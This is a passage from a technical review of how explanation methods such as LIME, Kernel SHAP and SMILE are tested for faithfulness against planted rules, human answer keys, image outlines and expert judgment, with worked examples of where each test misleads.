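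Models do not always follow a planted rule. The smallest of the five models followed it in only 33.7% of cases, and the other four in 88.4% to 96.5%. Delaunay therefore scored explanations only for cases in which the model followed the rule. Otherwise, an explanation could have been marked wrong for correctly showing that the model had not used the rule.

The table shows the results for four of the models together. For a rule with two code words, the score is the share of the two top-ranked words that are code words. Rules with one or three code words are scored the same way, using the top one or three words.

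| Planted rule | Cases | Removing one word at a time | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Either of two | 28 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Any of three | 28 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Both of two | 26 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| One code word, plus an inactive decoy | 24 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing one word at a time, the simplest form of output-shift attribution, failed in the cases expected from the "A or B" example, because the remaining code word kept the probability of "immediate" at 0.97 or higher. LIME had trouble with the same rules, probably because its locality weights are larger for masks that keep at least one code word. For the rule with three code words, LIME scored 0.57, not far above the 0.40 of a random ranking. Kernel SHAP also gives large weights to masks that keep very few words, where the prediction depends on whether a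 single code word is present.

Delaunay did not test SMILE. But SMILE also gives masked inputs less weight as more parts are removed, so it would probably have similar trouble when several features are each sufficient.

A planted rule may not account for everything the model does. In the cases with one code word, Kernel SHAP gave that word 87% of its positive attribution on average, and LIME gave it 84%. The rest could be error, or the model could have responded slightly to other words in the note.

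### Planting a rule in the data

Researchers can also plant a rule in the training data and let the model learn it, but this gives them less control. If every malignant training image contains a ruler, a network might learn to detect the ruler's shadow instead of the ruler itself. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) points out that nothing guarantees a model will learn the intended features.

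They start instead from a trained network and generate image patches with known effects on its output for a chosen class. One patch raises that output. They optimise a second, "null" patch so that adding or removing it barely changes the output, whether or not the first patch is present. A faithful explanation of the output should assign no importance to the null patch.

Khakzar and colleagues tested nine methods on 1,000 such images. Most of them use the network's internals, but the results are relevant to test design more generally. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, scored 0.047, where 0 is ideal. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, scored 1.03.

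In another test, either of two patches was enough to produce the output, so both deserved credit. Extremal Perturbation came last because keeping one patch is enough to preserve the prediction. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient-based method, came first, but it had also given a lot of credit to null patches. Khakzar and colleagues therefore suspect that it credits both patches only because it credits everything. A fair benchmark should include both features that the model uses and features that it ignores.

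*XAI-Units* (2025) is a software package containing models with controlled mechanisms, and datasets to match them. Because users know what behaviour to expect from each model, they can check whether an attribution method detects it.

### A known rule does not always fix the scores

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" only if features A and B are both present, and both are present in this input. Removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0, so each could get full credit. They could also split the credit equally, since they produced a single "yes" together. Both answers describe the rule correctly. The table compares this rule with "A or B", again with both features present.

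| Measure | Score of each feature, "A and B" | Score of each feature, "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Output shift when removed | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME, if the weight halves with each removal | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Output-shift attribution would fail on both rules under a benchmark that required scores of one half, as would Shapley values under one that required the effect of removal. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) provides artificial datasets for which researchers can compute the true Shapley values efficiently. They can use these datasets to measure how accurately a method estimates Shapley values, but not to determine whether Shapley values were the right quantity to estimate. Delaunay's test avoids this problem because it checks only whether the code words come first in the ranking.

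The equal split also loses information. A user who sees two scores of one half cannot tell whether removing one word would change the answer. Four outputs are enough to find out:

$$f(\text{A and B})-f(\text{A only})-f(\text{B only})+f(\text{neither}) .$$

This interaction is $1-0-0+0=1$ if the classifier requires both features and $1-1-1+0=-1$ if either is enough. Delaunay averaged such differences over different combinations of the other top-ranked words and checked whether the average identified the right words and the right type of rule. With probabilities, the average identified them for every rule that required both words, 82% of the "either of two" rules and 57% of the "any of three" rules.

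The failures came mostly from probabilities close to 1, where a large change in the evidence barely changes the probability. Delaunay gives an example in which removing a word lowers the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Using log-odds raised the success rate to 100% for "either of two" rules and 89% for "any of three" rules. It lowered the rate to 92% for rules that required both words, because log-odds magnify tiny differences between probabilities near 0.

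### The sickness test

A known rule may not even settle whether an explanation's score should be positive or negative. Lundberg and Lee showed this, perhaps unintentionally, with an invented sickness score that is 2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 5 for a patient with only one, and 0 for a patient with neither. Aslansefat and colleagues repeated the test with a third symptom, congestion, which has no effect on the sickness score.

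For a patient with both symptoms, SMILE and SHAP gave positive scores to fever and cough and zero to congestion, matching the human answers. LIME gave negative scores to all three. Its score for congestion is a small error, but its negative scores for fever and cough may not be errors.

If the patient's cough goes away, the sickness score rises from 2 to 5. Near this patient, having a cough therefore lowers the score by 3. The Shapley value averages this effect with what happens when there is no fever, where a cough raises the score from 0 to 5. The average is $(5-3)/2=1$. If each removal multiplies LIME's weight by $w$, its coefficient for either symptom is

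$$\frac{5w-3}{1+w} .$$

With equal weights ($w=1$), the coefficient is 1, the same as the Shapley value. It is negative when $w$ is below 0.6 and approaches −3 as $w$ approaches 0. The sign of LIME's coefficient therefore depends on how local the explanation is. SMILE's positive scores could come from averaging over clouds of points, which has much the same effect as a wider neighbourhood.

The human answers came from an online study in which 30 people divided the credit for a score of 2 among the symptoms. Lundberg and Lee used the most common answer. An answer of −3 for each symptom would have made little sense, because those numbers add up to −6 rather than 2. If participants had been asked how the score would change without the cough, the correct answer would have had the same sign as LIME's.

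In a second study, 52 people divided $5 among three men who had earned it together. The prize depended on the best individual result, and the men had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and nothing. Crediting each man with the amount the prize would fall if he alone were removed gives the first man $1 and the others nothing, which leaves $4 unassigned. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of the other methods in both studies.

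These participants had a better basis for their answers than most human judges because the models in the studies were simple enough to understand. Their agreement with SHAP is good evidence that Shapley values match common ideas about sharing credit, but it does not show that SHAP describes models more accurately than a method that answers a different question.

### The outline of a dog

For images, Aslansefat and colleagues compared explanations of one photograph with the outline of the dog in it. Their coverage score counts the highlighted pixels on the dog, subtracts the highlighted pixels elsewhere and divides by the size of the dog:

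$$\text{coverage}=\frac{(\text{highlighted pixels on the dog})-(\text{highlighted pixels off the dog})}{\text{all pixels of the dog}} .$$

The weighted version also accounts for how strongly the explanation highlights each pixel. It adds the scores of the pixels on the dog, subtracts the scores of the other pixels, and divides by the number of pixels in the image.

| Method | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
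|---|---|---|
| SMILE | 0.583 | 0.0282 |
| LIME | 0.508 | 0.0289 |
| BayLIME, without prior information | 0.508 | 0.0268 |

Aslansefat and colleagues conclude that SMILE was marginally better than both alternatives, but LIME has the highest weighted coverage, by about 2%. SMILE's lead in plain coverage is 7% of the dog's area, which could be a single superpixel. Weighted coverage also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score in an explanation would double a positive weighted coverage without changing which parts of the photograph stand out.

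Even a large, consistent lead would not show that SMILE was more faithful. If the classifier recognises the breed from the dog's face, which takes up a fifth of its body, an explanation that highlighted exactly the face would have a coverage of 0.2, while a program that outlined animals without querying the classifier would score 1. If the classifier relied on the grass behind the dog, a faithful explanation would get a negative score.

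An outline of the dog is more useful once someone has tested whether the classifier uses the background. If replacing the background with many others never changes the output, any highlighting outside the dog is probably a mistake. The outline still doesn't show which part of the dog matters.

### Labelled words

Dehghani and colleagues also used the keywords behind gSMILE's faithfulness score as the correct answers when measuring its accuracy, with 64 perturbed versions of each prompt and models that are now old. Besides the AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, they reported how often the heat maps and the labels agreed on whether a word was important, which was 70% for GPT-3.5, 76% for Llama and 82% for Claude.

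These figures are less impressive compared with simple baselines. In "What is the meaning of life?", the words labeled important are "meaning" and "life". A heat map that marked no words would agree with the labels on four of the six words, or 67%. Ranking the words by length, without using a language model, gives an AUROC of 0.94 for this prompt. Short English words such as "of" and "the" seldom name the subject of a question, so a method can match such labels without detecting anything about the model.

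A low score against the labels could also come from either a fault in the explanation or a peculiarity of the model. Llama's F1 score, which penalises both missed keywords and false alarms, was the lowest at 0.40, compared with 0.67 for Claude. Dehghani and colleagues interpret this as Llama sometimes failing to identify all the keywords, but it could equally mean that gSMILE explained Llama less well.

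### An expert on crime is not an expert on the model

*Geo-SMILE* checked its explanations of the model that predicts crime in Hull against the judgment of one crime expert. In advance, the expert chose the ten most relevant of the 30 predictors and marked the parts of the city that were most informative about crime patterns, which covered 58 of the 168 areas.

Seven of *Geo-SMILE*'s ten highest-ranked predictors were on the expert's list, whereas a random choice would include about three. The AUROC was 0.85. The expert had marked 16 of the 20 areas with the largest GeoSensitivity, compared with about seven for a random choice.

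The agreement on areas did not extend beyond the top 20. Over all 168 areas, the AUROC was 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. Based on the published counts, among the other 148 areas, one the expert had marked outranked an unmarked one 47% to 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The 16 matches are also weaker evidence than they seem. The significance test treats the areas as interchangeable, but neighbouring areas tend to be alike, and an expert is likely to mark them in groups.

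The more basic problem is that the expert knows about crime in Hull but not about the model that predicts it. The predictors include crime counts from each of the previous three months and averages over the last three and six months. A model could rely mainly on last month's count or mainly on the three-month average and predict about equally well. The expert can't tell from knowing the city which of these the model relies on.

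For locations, actual crime patterns and what the model relies on differ even more. The model's $R^2$ was 0.8952 with the coordinates of each area and 0.8957 without them, so including coordinates did not improve its accuracy. The expert marked places where crime patterns are informative, while GeoSensitivity measures how predictions change when an area is given another area's coordinates. A model that already has each area's crime history might predict crime well in the places the expert marked while hardly using their coordinates.

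A comparison with an expert therefore tests both whether the explanation describes the model and whether the model relies on what the expert considers important. If other evidence has shown that the explanation is faithful, a mismatch would suggest that the model relies on something unexpected, such as a ruler. Without that evidence, either the explanation or the model could be at fault. *Geo-SMILE* presents the expert's list as a substitute for true attributions, which are generally unavailable for real data, and recommends future tests on models with known responses.

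### Different answer keys favour different methods

Delaunay's study also includes human answer keys, and the methods rank differently under these than under the planted rules. In one task, a model predicted whether one sentence follows from another, and the key was the words that at least two of three people had highlighted. In the other, it predicted the urgency of invented emergency cases, and the key was the sentences describing serious clinical signs, such as very low blood pressure. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that matched each key when the model had three possible answers.

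| Answer key | Removing one word at a time | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that people highlighted | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Sentences with clinical signs | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

Removing one word at a time ranked first of the three methods on both keys, although it had missed many of the code words when any one of several was enough. Kernel SHAP, which had found every code word, ranked last. The differences are small and come from the smallest model alone, so they do not prove that the methods' true order is reversed. But the human keys alone would have given no reason to suspect that removing one word at a time can fail badly.

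Delaunay counted only cases that the model had classified correctly, to keep its mistakes from affecting the comparison. But the model classified only 64% of the emergency cases correctly, and could have reached some of its correct answers by relying on words other than the clinical signs. In those cases, an explanation that highlighted the clinical signs would have scored well but been wrong about the model.
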